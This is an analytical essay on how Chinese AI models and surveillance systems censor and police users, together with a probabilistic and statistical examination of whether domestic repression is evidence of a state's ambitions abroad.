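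Models that did answer often gave slanted accounts. When shown a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, mentioned in English that the Chinese government had persecuted the group. In Simplified Chinese, it called the group a danger to public safety and warned the user to resist "cults". In a 2026 CIVICUS interview titled *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Ryan used the words of the title to describe the wider use of such systems. Users may find slanted answers harder to detect than refusals, because a slanted answer can look complete.

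The pattern of refusals suggests that the censors particularly fear people gathering in public to challenge authority. On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered only 85% of prompts in a control group that was mainly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations. Both Qwen and GLM, another Chinese model, were much more likely to discuss the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, than the Tiananmen massacre. The campaign caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, so the filters don't simply block whatever embarrasses the Party most.

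Evasive answers can have causes other than censorship. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to name Hu Jintao, China's former president, in a photograph, probably because of privacy rules. The results for the Chinese model DeepSeek were inconclusive because the version the researchers tested may have been too weak to recognise what some images showed.

### How companies censor their users

Chinese law makes companies responsible for policing what people post on their platforms. This has created a market in which the largest technology companies sell smaller ones the censorship software they need to comply. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that checks text, images, audio and video. Its tools can also assign users risk scores, increase penalties for repeat offenders and monitor group chats in workplace software.

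Baidu's version estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, then blocks it, limits its spread or holds it for review. Customers can run the software on their own servers, which suits state bodies that have to keep their data in China. Smaller companies sell more specialised products. Eefung, based in the southern city of Changsha, offers governments and businesses software that tracks public opinion online and alerts them early to growing controversies. Because these companies compete for customers, the party-state gets cheaper and better censorship without developing most of it itself.

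AI now does much of the censoring, but companies still need human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues looked at about 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become sensitive news. Most jobs were entry-level, and the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Reviewers handle satire, coded language and new slang, and some jobs require Uyghur or Tibetan.

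Job advertisements also ask reviewers to report posts that the censorship software missed or blocked by mistake, so that engineers can improve it. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology advances. But the Party's priorities change, and people still have to update the software when a harmless phrase becomes politically sensitive.

### The calibration dilemma

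Mistakes are a larger problem when the police use AI to predict who will cause trouble. The software gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough for the police to act. If they lower the threshold, the police will catch more real opponents but also pursue more innocent people, some of whom may turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

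The dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare. Suppose a city has a million residents, 100 of whom are real threats, and the software correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the threats, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900 residents, or about 10,000 people. The police will have a list of roughly 10,100 names, and fewer than one in 100 will be a real threat.

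The police could raise the threshold until the software flagged only one innocent person in 1,000. That would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, but the software might then catch only 70 of the 100 threats and miss the other 30.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the software were right 99.99% of the time, the same city would have about 100 false alarms, one for each real threat. Police can also check the first list by other means, as officials did in Xinjiang, and better AI could make those checks much cheaper.

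Their arguments about data are stronger. People who know the police are watching use coded language, leave their phones at home or move their conversations to private chats, so software trained on past behaviour may miss current opponents. Local officials also distort the figures they report, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats to suit their superiors. A paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes a similar "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which heavier repression leaves less useful information for training AI. Informants can fill some of the gap, but they too may tell officials what they want to hear.

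The dilemma matters much less when police are looking for a particular person. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can be good at recognising someone whose picture is already on file. AI recognised the fugitive in Hangzhou this way. This task is much easier than finding a future protester among a million strangers.

### Health codes and the 2022 protests

Two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's cases come from the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese health-code apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people received a red code by mistake and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

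In 2022 a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province, and depositors tried to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red. The officials stopped the people they meant to stop, so the case is better evidence of how easily they could turn a public health tool against people with a grievance than of a calibration error. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat it as a failure of the system, and it did damage public trust.

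Later that year, anger at the lockdowns became open protest. In October, banners on a bridge in Beijing attacked the surveillance state and called for resistance to a "dictator". In November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that censors could ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the Covid rules yet.

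Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a government tightens control too far and then suddenly loosens it. But the protests were mainly against the lockdowns, and the government was also under economic strain, so it is hard to say how much surveillance errors contributed. The protests do show that a vast network of cameras and informants could not stop people from demonstrating in several cities at about the same time.

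The cameras were more useful to the police after the protests. According to Ryan and colleagues, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The government gave way on the lockdowns but still pursued some of the people who had protested against them.

### When a government accepts the errors

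The calibration dilemma matters only if wrongly punishing people harms the government. A regime willing to punish the innocent may accept 10,000 wrongful interrogations to find 99 opponents. In Xinjiang, early versions of the IJOP wrongly classed some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the system without question.

Other parts of the justice system also make it harder to be lenient than harsh. Prosecutors in Shanghai use an AI system that recommends whether to bring a case and what sentence to seek. If it recommends prosecution and a prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The same applies if the system recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation.

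Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false alarms waste police time and turn people against the regime. How much this matters depends on who the victims are. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, and the state had enough police in Xinjiang to suppress their anger. The government retreated from the lockdowns, which affected people in the largest cities, most of them from the Han majority. The dilemma therefore seems to limit how many people the Party can repress at once more than how harshly it can treat a small group.

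Enforcement may be another limit. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an essay in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that surveillance is of little use unless people act on it, and that those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. This applies to grid policing as much as to AI, since both depend on large numbers of local staff.

### Whom the systems target and what officials gain

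Some of the systems' jobs, such as finding fugitives or reporting broken streetlights, would be useful under any government. But the systems also have political targets, including petitioners, street protesters, religious movements, ethnic minorities and bank customers who want their savings back. Most of these people have no plan to overthrow the Party, and the bank customers were not asking for political change. However, they all might organise outside the Party's control, and preventing this is central to regime security, the Party's aim of staying in power.

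The leadership takes the same view of the internet. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on governing the internet, including with AI, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*. The rules for AI models similarly treat advice on planning a peaceful demonstration as a safety risk.

Local officials have their own reasons to cooperate, because Beijing judges them partly on whether they keep their own districts stable. They therefore try to prevent petitions and "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. This helps explain why police buy facial recognition just after unrest, and why officials in Henan would misuse the health codes. A crowd of angry depositors would have counted against those officials, and Beijing might never have noticed the red codes used to prevent one. Local officials would have these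 incentives whether or not the Party had any ambitions abroad.

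## When is repression at home evidence of aims abroad?

Nathan Robinson argues in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. To identify dangerous states, he says, we should ask which are aggressive, meaning that they pose threats beyond their own borders. He says Amodei gives no evidence that China is aggressive in this sense.

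To show that aggression abroad doesn't require authoritarian rule at home, Robinson points to the United States, a democracy that invaded Vietnam, overthrew foreign governments and fought a series of wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He finds nothing comparable in China's record. His examples show that elections don't guarantee restraint abroad, but repressive governments might still be more aggressive on average, which statistical studies would have to test. Robinson is also answering an argument about authoritarian governments in general, and a proponent could argue instead from what China's government has done.

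Such a proponent might say that governments treat people well either because they have scruples or because those people could retaliate. Vietnam has an army and Germany can take its trade elsewhere, so the Party's good behaviour towards them reveals little about its scruples. Its treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang reveals a good deal about those scruples, because the Uyghurs had no army, no effective vote and no independent court. There is no obvious reason to think that the officials who filled the camps would feel more sympathy for Norwegians. If advanced AI left other countries as helpless as the Uyghurs were in 2017, being outside China would not protect them.

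Jackson Wagner made a short version of this argument in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a discussion that Tomás B. started on the forum LessWrong. Wagner credited Xi with some real concern about poverty and inequality, but he thought the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong was a bad sign in anyone who might be entrusted with the future of civilisation.

Wagner was asking whom to trust with overwhelming power, and the reply to Robinson is sound on that question. It is much weaker on whether the Party would seek power over foreigners. A government may be no more scrupulous abroad than at home, but its motives there are very different. People in Xinjiang could protest, riot or try to secede, any of which would threaten the Party's hold on the territory, while Norwegians pose no such threat. Repression at home suggests that the Party would also repress foreigners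 if it had power over them, but it isn't evidence that the Party wants that power.

The distinction between home and abroad matters less when the Party believes that people outside China threaten its rule, as it believes of Uyghur exiles. The Party could then harm people in other countries to protect its hold on power, without any wish to rule them.

### Restraint, skill and ambition

China's domestic record could show that the Party lacks moral or legal restraint, that it is skilled at building systems of control, or that it wants to rule more people. The argument that China would seek dominance abroad depends on the desire to rule more people, but most of the evidence is about restraint and skill.

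Xinjiang provides direct evidence of a lack of restraint. Officials there filled the camps before regional law explicitly authorised them, and no court or newspaper stopped them. In the discussion that Tomás B. started, Erich Grunewald lists voters, a free press, the judiciary and non-profit organisations as checks that might restrain an AI project in the United States. These checks are much weaker in China, and they are just as weak in foreign policy as at home.

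A government without scruples can still be cautious, though, as the Party was when it gave up the Covid lockdowns. In Xinjiang it acted against people who could not fight back, in a place where it already controlled the police and the courts. Invading a country with an army and allies would be much riskier, so the treatment of Uyghurs is poor evidence of how much risk the Party would accept.

China's repression at home also shows that its government is skilled at surveillance, although most of the systems it uses depend on staff and records that the Party has only in China. Even if all of these systems worked abroad, that skill would not prove that the government wants to use them there.

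China's record of repression at home doesn't directly show whether the Party wants to rule more people, because nearly everyone in that record already lived under its rule. An observer has to infer that wish from something else, perhaps ideology. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter named Ben suggested asking whether a government thinks its values are right for everyone or only for its own people. He imagined a Chinese AI that approved of Confucian thought for China and didn't mind foreigners having worse philosophies, as long as they did China no harm. He also imagined an American AI that thought democracy was good for everybody, and so considered the Taliban a problem even if they never dealt with America again. Ben finds American values more appealing, but he thinks believing in universal truths raises the risk of one power dominating the world.

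Ben was giving his impression of two political cultures, and a state might want dominance for wealth or safety without wanting to convert anyone. Still, the domestic record has some bearing on his question. Baidu's model Ernie was more hostile to Falun Gong in Chinese than in English, which is easier to explain if the censors worry mainly about what Chinese people believe. Alibaba's international service left most sensitive questions unanswered for customers abroad too, which fits this explanation less well, although the company may find one filter cheaper than two.

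### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Evidence can be shocking and true without helping anyone choose between two explanations. Heuer (1999) uses fever as an example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause one. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he suggests asking, for each hypothesis, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

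The likelihood ratio compares the answers. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that someone who has not yet considered the domestic record thinks there is a 20% chance that the Party seeks global dominance and an 80% chance that it seeks only regime security. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that a party seeking dominance would build China's system of surveillance and repression, and a 70% chance that a party seeking only regime security would.

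In a hypothetical group of 100 such parties, 20 seek dominance, and 18 of them build the system. The other 80 seek only regime security, and 56 of them build it. Of the 74 parties with the system, 18, or about 24%, seek dominance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so learning that a party has built the system raises the estimate that it seeks dominance by only four percentage points, from 20% to about 24%.

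The estimate is much higher if inward-looking parties rarely build such systems. If the probability that they build one is 0.3, only 24 of the 80 do, so 18 of the 42 parties with the system seek dominance. The ratio is now 3, and the estimate rises to about 43%.

The starting estimate matters as well:

| Estimate before considering the domestic record | Estimate afterwards, if 70% of inward-looking parties would build the system | Estimate afterwards, if 30% would |
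|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 20% | 24% | 43% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% |

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and a fuller calculation would include intermediate aims, such as primacy in Asia. Most people would accept that a party bent on dominance would also want firm control at home, so the 0.9 is not very controversial. The dispute is about how often one-party states with no great ambitions abroad would build the same controls. If someone starts with a 20% probability that the party seeks dominance, China's record at home raises it above 50% only if fewer than 22.5% of such states would build them.

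*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the inverse fallacy, in which people confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. A proponent would commit this fallacy by reasoning that because a party set on dominance would surely build a surveillance state, a party that has built one is surely set on dominance.

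The severity of the abuses in Xinjiang does not settle the matter either, because it favours the dominance hypothesis only if ambition abroad explains it better than fear at home does. Very few governments of any kind would detain so large a share of a minority. If the probability of doing so were 0.09 for a party seeking dominance and 0.07 for one seeking only regime security, the ratio would again be about 1.3 and the estimate would still be 24%.

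The ratio could even be below 1. Leaders who feel safe at home need cameras in every village less and have more money for a navy, so very heavy policing might suggest a government too worried about its own people to think of ruling others. If the probability of such policing were 0.6 for a party seeking dominance and 0.7 for one seeking regime security, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 18%.

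Proponents who argue from the stakes may find even 20% alarming enough, but then the domestic record adds little to their argument.

### Counting one motive three times

Proponents usually cite several kinds of repression together, and a long list feels stronger than a single item. If someone treats Xinjiang, grid policing and censorship as three independent signs of a wish for dominance, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and the estimate rises from 20% to 87%.

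But one motive, the fear of organised opposition, could explain all three. An observer who knows that the Party acted on this fear in Xinjiang would expect neighbourhood informants and blocked posts whether or not the Party has ambitions abroad. If the three signs count as only one piece of evidence, the combined ratio is still 3 and the estimate should stay at 43%. The right figure is between 43% and 87%, and it is closer to 43% the more completely a single motive explains the three systems.

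People make this mistake even when the overlap is plain. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which people using Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and the tendency grew stronger when the overlap was made more obvious. In their own experiment, they gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented police cases, and those who used the method judged probabilities no more coherently than those who did not. Heuer's question is still useful, but his procedure does not protect against counting the same evidence twice.

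The same error can occur in the starting estimate. An analyst who starts at 20% because of what they have read about Xinjiang has already counted that evidence and should not raise the estimate again because of it. The starting estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how often powerful states have sought dominance.

### Choosing which states to compare

The choice between 0.7 and 0.3 ought to depend on other one-party states, but an analyst can support almost any answer by choosing which ones to compare with China. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union combined terror at home with conquest abroad. Enver Hoxha's Albania and Ne Win's Burma were also harsh one-party states, but both largely shut themselves off from the world.

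A fairer test would start with inward-looking states, chosen without regard to how they policed their people, and count how many built something like China's system. The result would depend on how similar the system had to be. Most one-party states probably qualify if informants, secret files and censorship are enough, but China may be the only example if the system must use AI to select members of a minority for mass detention. A historical count would also understate how many inward-looking governments would build such a system if they could, because earlier governments such as Hoxha's could not buy facial recognition.

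Analysts therefore need to choose the comparison group before they look at the results. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an article in the journal International Security, proposes that personal biases and organisations' interests influence which signs of an adversary's intentions leaders and intelligence agencies find credible. The same could be true of both an AI company that wants export controls and a critic such as Robinson, who considers the United States the greater danger.

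### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Heuer uses a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is much more useful evidence, because it would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate. By the same reasoning, Beijing's public assurances that it does not seek hegemony are weak evidence of its aims, because it would probably give them whether or not it sought hegemony.

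Scholars disagree about how much anyone can learn from Chinese statements. In *What Does China Want?*, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan read them as evidence that Beijing's intentions have stayed much the same. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Correspondence*, a set of letters to International Security in which Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses when it criticizes the country. In an earlier exchange in the same journal, also titled *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) debated with Sebastian Rosato whether great powers can discern one another's intentions at all.

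Private statements would be better evidence of aims abroad. In Xinjiang, leaked speeches and police files revealed far more than the public claims about vocational training. If a similar leak showed Party leaders discussing how to govern other countries, it would be strong evidence that the Party seeks dominance, because a party that cared only about regime security would have little reason to discuss this.

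Outsiders can also watch how the Party treats foreigners who pose no danger to it. If it seeks only regime security, it is likely to put pressure mainly on exiles, critics and governments that shelter them, and to ease that pressure when they comply. If it seeks dominance, it is likely to also try to control matters that don't affect its survival, such as who governs a distant country, and to prepare forces that could occupy one. Its claim to Taiwan is a less useful test, because the Party might pursue it with either aim.

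The absence of such preparations would also be evidence, but only if outsiders could expect to see them. Heuer notes that the steps an adversary has not taken to prepare an attack may matter more than those it has. He also warns against ruling out deception just because nobody has found any. A state that wants to dominate others but is still too weak to do so has good reason to hide its aims.

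## Do governments that repress their own people start more conflicts?

The idea that a government's conduct at home predicts its conduct abroad is older than the debate about AI. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov argued that peace and human rights depend on each other. Natan Sharansky, who worked with Sakharov and spent nine years in Soviet prisons, later became an Israeli minister and turned the idea into a rule for foreign policy. He argued that a government that abuses its own citizens will not respect its neighbours either, and that rulers who govern by fear need foreign enemies to justify it. Both men knew the Soviet Union best, and it fitted the rule well because it repressed its own people and dominated eastern Europe.

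In *Human Rights and National Security* (2004), the legal scholar William Burke-White looked for the same pattern in the wars since 1990. He listed eight major international conflicts, set aside those that the United Nations had authorised or that he considered self-defence, and checked the human rights record of each remaining aggressor. Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990, had the worst possible score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. The four states whose armies entered Congo from 1998 also had poor records, as did Ethiopia and Eritrea, which fought each other in 1999. Burke-White concluded that a state's human rights record was a good proxy for its potential for aggression. He thought this gave the United States a security reason to pay attention to abuses in places such as Tibet.

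He also wrote that there were too few wars in the period to prove a correlation statistically, and his method has other problems. He started with wars and identified who began them, so he didn't count repressive governments that attacked nobody. He treated Serbia's campaign in Kosovo as aggression between states, although Kosovo was part of Yugoslavia at the time. Counting domestic repression as aggression abroad makes the two correlate by definition.

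Burke-White's theory also allows for governments that respect human rights attacking governments that don't, partly to protect the people living under them. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 therefore fits the theory, whether or not it was lawful. Only an attack by one rights-respecting country on another would have counted against the theory, and Burke-White found none.

### What the statistical studies found

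A better test also counts the years without conflict. Most researchers use a database of militarized interstate disputes, cases where one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Both wars and troop deployments to a disputed border count. They combine these records with ratings of how each government treats its own people, then estimate how much repression affects the likelihood of conflict when other factors, such as military strength, stay the same.

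Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore did much of the early work. In *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence* (2003), they studied how states behaved once they were in a dispute. States that discriminated more against ethnic minorities tended to be more hostile and were more likely to use force first. This is the result most relevant to Xinjiang, but it doesn't show that such states get into more disputes. In *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2003), they combined ethnic discrimination with gender inequality and state repression to identify "rogue" states, and again studied which states used force first.

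*Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (2006) found that states with bad scores for discrimination and repression were more likely than others to become involved in disputes, including violent ones. However, a country that is attacked also counts as "involved", so this result alone doesn't show which states were the aggressors.

The same researchers also published a null result, which Trumbore (2008) summarises in *Current Projects (Updated July 2010)*. They studied states that American officials had consistently called rogues, and others that met the officials' criteria, such as sponsoring terrorism or pursuing banned weapons. Between 1980 and 2001 these states were no more likely than others to get into disputes, to start them or to use force first. A government's treatment of its own people was therefore a better guide to its conduct than whether Washington considered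 it a rogue. That supports arguments based on Xinjiang over those that simply call China a rogue state.

Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram studied pairs of countries in *The Human Rights Peace* (2006). They reasoned that a government that respects human rights has placed limits on itself and chosen to settle political disputes without violence. They found that countries with good human rights records were more peaceful towards each other, whether or not they were democracies.

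*Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict* (Peterson and Graham, 2011) used data from 1981 to 2001 and found that conflict was least likely between two countries that both respected their citizens' physical safety, and most likely when only one did. Two abusive governments fell in between, with what the researchers call a somewhat weaker peace.

By this measure, China and the United States, or China and Japan, would be unequal pairs at higher risk of conflict. But the risk comes from the mismatch, and the country that better respects human rights may be the one that starts the conflict. In *The Constructivist Peace* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter quotes Peterson and Graham's warning that setting up an "outpost of democracy" in an authoritarian region could increase violence there. Carpenter also says that other researchers should try to replicate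 these studies, which all use different and imperfect measures of human rights.

*Rogue states and territorial disputes* (Mitchell and Trumbore, 2014) found the largest effect. A bad human rights record raised a state's chance of challenging another state's claim to territory by as much as 500%. This is relevant to China, which has many border disputes. But a government can claim territory without using force, and most governments that do so don't want to rule the neighboring country.

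### How much difference repression makes

Calla Hummel's *Repression and International Conflict* (2014), a master's report at the University of Texas, gives enough detail to show the size of the effect. It uses 4,482 country-years (one country in one year) from 166 countries between 1976 and 2004. It measures repression with the Political Terror Scale, which researchers compile from Amnesty International and US State Department reports. The scale runs from 1, where people do not go to prison for their beliefs and torture is virtually unknown, to 5, where everyone is at risk of imprisonment, torture or death at the hands of the state.

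Hummel tested whether a country's score in one year predicted whether it would start a dispute in the next. With controls for national capabilities, number of borders, civil war and type of government, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of starting a dispute by 1.18. Countries started disputes in 27% of country-years. For a country with that risk, one more point would raise the chance to about 30%. Moving from the best score to the worst would nearly double the odds.

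The effect looks larger in the raw figures. Governments that scored 4 or more made up 15% of the sample but started 25% of the disputes. On those figures, a very repressive government had roughly a 44% chance of starting a dispute in the following year, compared with 24% for the rest. The likelihood ratio is a little over 2, but it applies only to the hypothesis that a government will start some kind of dispute within a year. More than half the time, even the most repressive governments did not start one, although a threat alone would have counted.

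A country's power matters more than repression. According to the same model, a state with an extra tenth of the world's measured capabilities, which include population and industrial production, has more than five times the odds of starting a dispute. China would therefore be likely to start many disputes even if it did not repress its own people, as would any equally powerful country.

Hummel's main models use the level of repression, although Hummel describes the results as showing what happens when a government becomes more repressive. When Hummel used the change in the score instead, the effect was not statistically significant, and it reappeared only for increases to 4 or 5. Much of the overall effect may therefore come from lasting differences between countries. For example, a government in a dangerous region might repress its people and start conflicts for decades without one causing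 the other.

The way the data separate attackers from victims is also a problem. Hummel reports that each extra point on the scale cut the odds of being a target by about half, and concludes that extreme repression "virtually guarantees" that no state will attack. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, during the study period, when Iraq was one of the most repressive countries in the world. The data contain 1,212 country-years in which a country started a dispute and only 154 in which it was the target. Hummel attributes this gap to countries joining together to attack one target, but such alliances would have to be very common and very large to produce a ratio of eight to one.

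The coding seems more likely to have counted some targets as initiators. If so, the safest figure is the one for involvement of any kind, because it does not depend on who started the dispute. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of involvement by only 1.06, and the result was not statistically significant with all the controls included.

Gibler and Little show in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* that the underlying database combines military action against other states with action against foreign private citizens, such as the crew of a fishing boat. Action against private citizens is included only if their government protests. Gibler and Little argue that this mixture biases most studies of conflict. It could be a particular problem here, because a state with brutal police and coastguards may mistreat more foreigners and so appear in more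 recorded disputes, even if it has no plans against their countries.

Even a perfect database of disputes would not answer the question about China, because none of these studies measures attempts to dominate other countries. A brief border clash can count as much as the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the 166 countries were also too weak to dominate their own region, so an average across them is weak evidence of what a repressive government would do with overwhelming power. The best historical evidence would come from great powers, but there have been too few of them for this kind of statistics.

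### Why repression might lead to conflict

The reason for the correlation matters as much as its size, because some explanations would apply to China and others would not.

The explanation that would help proponents most is that officials who settle arguments at home by force come to see force as normal and do the same abroad. Caprioli and Trumbore draw on feminist scholarship that links violence in the family, in society and between states. If habit were the only cause, two abusive governments should fight each other more than any other pair, but Peterson and Graham found that they don't. Their explanation is that governments with similar habits have less to quarrel about.

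A second explanation is that repressive rulers don't have to answer to anyone. Burke-White argues that basic rights give more people a voice in politics, even in a country without elections. They also make it harder for a government to put the burden of a war on people with no influence, for example by forcing them to fight. A government that can silence its critics and conscript anyone it likes has less to lose by going to war.

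This is plausible, but other powerful members of a regime can also restrain a ruler. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared different kinds of dictatorship. She found that civilian regimes in which such people could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent than democracies. Military officers tended to be more willing than civilians to use force. In regimes ruled by one person, nobody could reliably restrain or remove a reckless leader, and those who rose to the top were often inclined to use force.

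Weeks calls the civilian regimes "machines" and the one-man regimes "bosses" or "strongmen", depending on the leader's background. She places Mao among the unchecked rulers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Jessica Weeks*. The Party later moved towards collective leadership, but Xi Jinping has concentrated much of the power in himself again, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. If Weeks is right, forecasting China's conduct well depends on knowing whether anyone in the Politburo can still stop Xi. The surveillance of ordinary people is weak evidence of this, because either a machine or a boss could run the camps in Xinjiang.

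Hummel proposes a third explanation, that repression signals to foreign rivals that a government is willing to use force, because crushing dissent is expensive and hard to undo. Repression also prepares the government for war by strengthening its security forces and removing people who might obstruct the war effort. Democracies sometimes do this too. Before and during the First World War, the US government arrested and executed members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, which weakened its ability to organise general strikes.

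Xinjiang fits this explanation badly. A signal only works if rivals can see it, but Beijing denied what the camps were. The campaign expanded the security forces, but the new staff were mostly police and officials who visited homes, and they would be of little use in a war with Japan or the United States.

The last explanation is diversion, the idea that leaders with trouble at home start disputes abroad to distract the public or unite it behind them. This is close to Sharansky's view that rulers who govern by fear need enemies. Hummel reports that scholars have found no statistical support for diversion. In one study Hummel discusses, Enterline and Gleditsch treated repression and foreign conflict between 1948 and 1982 as two options open to a leader facing unrest. They found that threats at home made repression more likely, but that the decisions to repress and to fight abroad were independent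 of each other, which counts against predicting one from the other.

Repression and war can also require the same soldiers. *International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* argues that a state fighting abroad may have fewer resources for repression at home, which gives insurgents an opportunity. A government that fears its own people therefore has a reason to avoid foreign wars. This effect may be weak in China, which has separate forces for policing and for war, but it is a reason to doubt that repression at home naturally leads to conflict abroad.

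### When foreign threats cause repression

Causation may also run the other way, from foreign threats to repression. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) studied developing countries from 1980 to 2016 and found that foreign threats had two opposite effects. They increased repression by giving leaders political cover to act against their opponents, but also reduced it by pushing leaders to build up the state's capacity to govern.

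Their first finding allows for a simple alternative to the story about violent habits, in which a foreign threat causes both repression and conflict. A government that faces a hostile neighbour might lock up people it suspects of disloyalty and later clash with that neighbour. The figures would show repression followed by conflict, even though the repression didn't cause the conflict.

Hummel tries to address this by comparing repression in one year with conflict in the next, and by accounting for how long a country has been at peace. This rules out the simplest error, in which a war has already begun and causes repression in the same year. But rivalries can last for decades and leaders can often see a war coming, so repression may still be a response to an expected war. Hummel's own example is Iraq, which killed opponents as it prepared to invade Iran and later Kuwait. Repression there was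 a useful warning sign, but stopping the executions might not have prevented the wars.

China's crackdown in Xinjiang may partly fit the pattern that Artabe and colleagues describe, if Greitens and colleagues are right that fear of Uyghur militants abroad influenced its timing. The threat came from small armed groups, not another state, but the Party may still repress harder when it feels in danger from abroad. If so, a new round of repression could be a sign of fear rather than growing ambition.

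### Democracies that intervene abroad and dictatorships that don't

The United States led four of the eight conflicts on Burke-White's list, which is awkward for his argument. They were the Gulf War of 1991, the bombing of Serbia in 1999, the attack on Afghanistan in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. His definitions don't count some of these as aggression, and there were good arguments for at least the Gulf War. But a small country trying to predict which great power might bomb it would have learned little from how each power treated its own citizens.

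One of the best-supported findings in political science is that democracies almost never go to war with each other. As Tomz and Weeks (2013) note in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, democracies avoid war mainly with other democracies. Voters' dislike of the costs of war doesn't explain this pattern, because it should make democracies peaceful towards everyone.

Respect for rights can even motivate intervention. Burke-White argues that people who believe in universal rights want them for foreigners too, which restrains their governments from attacking free countries but may encourage them to attack abusive ones. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) write in *A Matter of Principle* that American leaders regularly claim that local people welcome US troops, which implies a powerful moral case for war.

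Nineteenth-century Britain is the clearest example of a country that was fairly free at home and domineering abroad. It had an elected parliament (though most adults could not vote), independent courts and a lively press, and it ruled hundreds of millions of people who had no say in its government. It also fought wars with China. In 1857 the House of Commons condemned the government over the conflict that became the Second Opium War, but the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election and won. Britain's institutions worked as designed, but they did not protect the Chinese, who had no vote.

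There are also repressive governments that don't fit the pattern. Turkmenistan has been one of the world's most closed dictatorships since independence in 1991, and its official foreign policy is permanent neutrality. North Korea is at least as repressive and far more aggressive. In Hummel's data, it started a dispute nearly every year from 1976 to 2004. But it mostly threatened a few enemies, and it never came close to dominating any of them.

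An average tendency always has exceptions, so these cases don't disprove one. But they suggest that a state needs power and opportunity to dominate others, and that good institutions at home don't reliably stop it from doing so. Britain and the United States intervened around the world when they were far more powerful than the countries they attacked. That supports Aschenbrenner's worry that overwhelming power would tempt anyone.

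### Why abusive governments seem more dangerous

Many people find it obvious that a government that tortures its own citizens is a danger to others. Tomz and Weeks (2020) studied this intuition with survey experiments, and Xu, Chewning and Wang (2025) repeated the test in *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are*.

The researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults in late 2022 and another 4,002 in September 2023. Everyone read about an imaginary democracy that was half as strong as the United States, had unclear motives and was within six months of building its first nuclear bomb. Half the participants read that the country imprisoned or tortured its citizens for their beliefs, and the other half read that it did not. The researchers then asked whether the United States should attack the country's nuclear sites.

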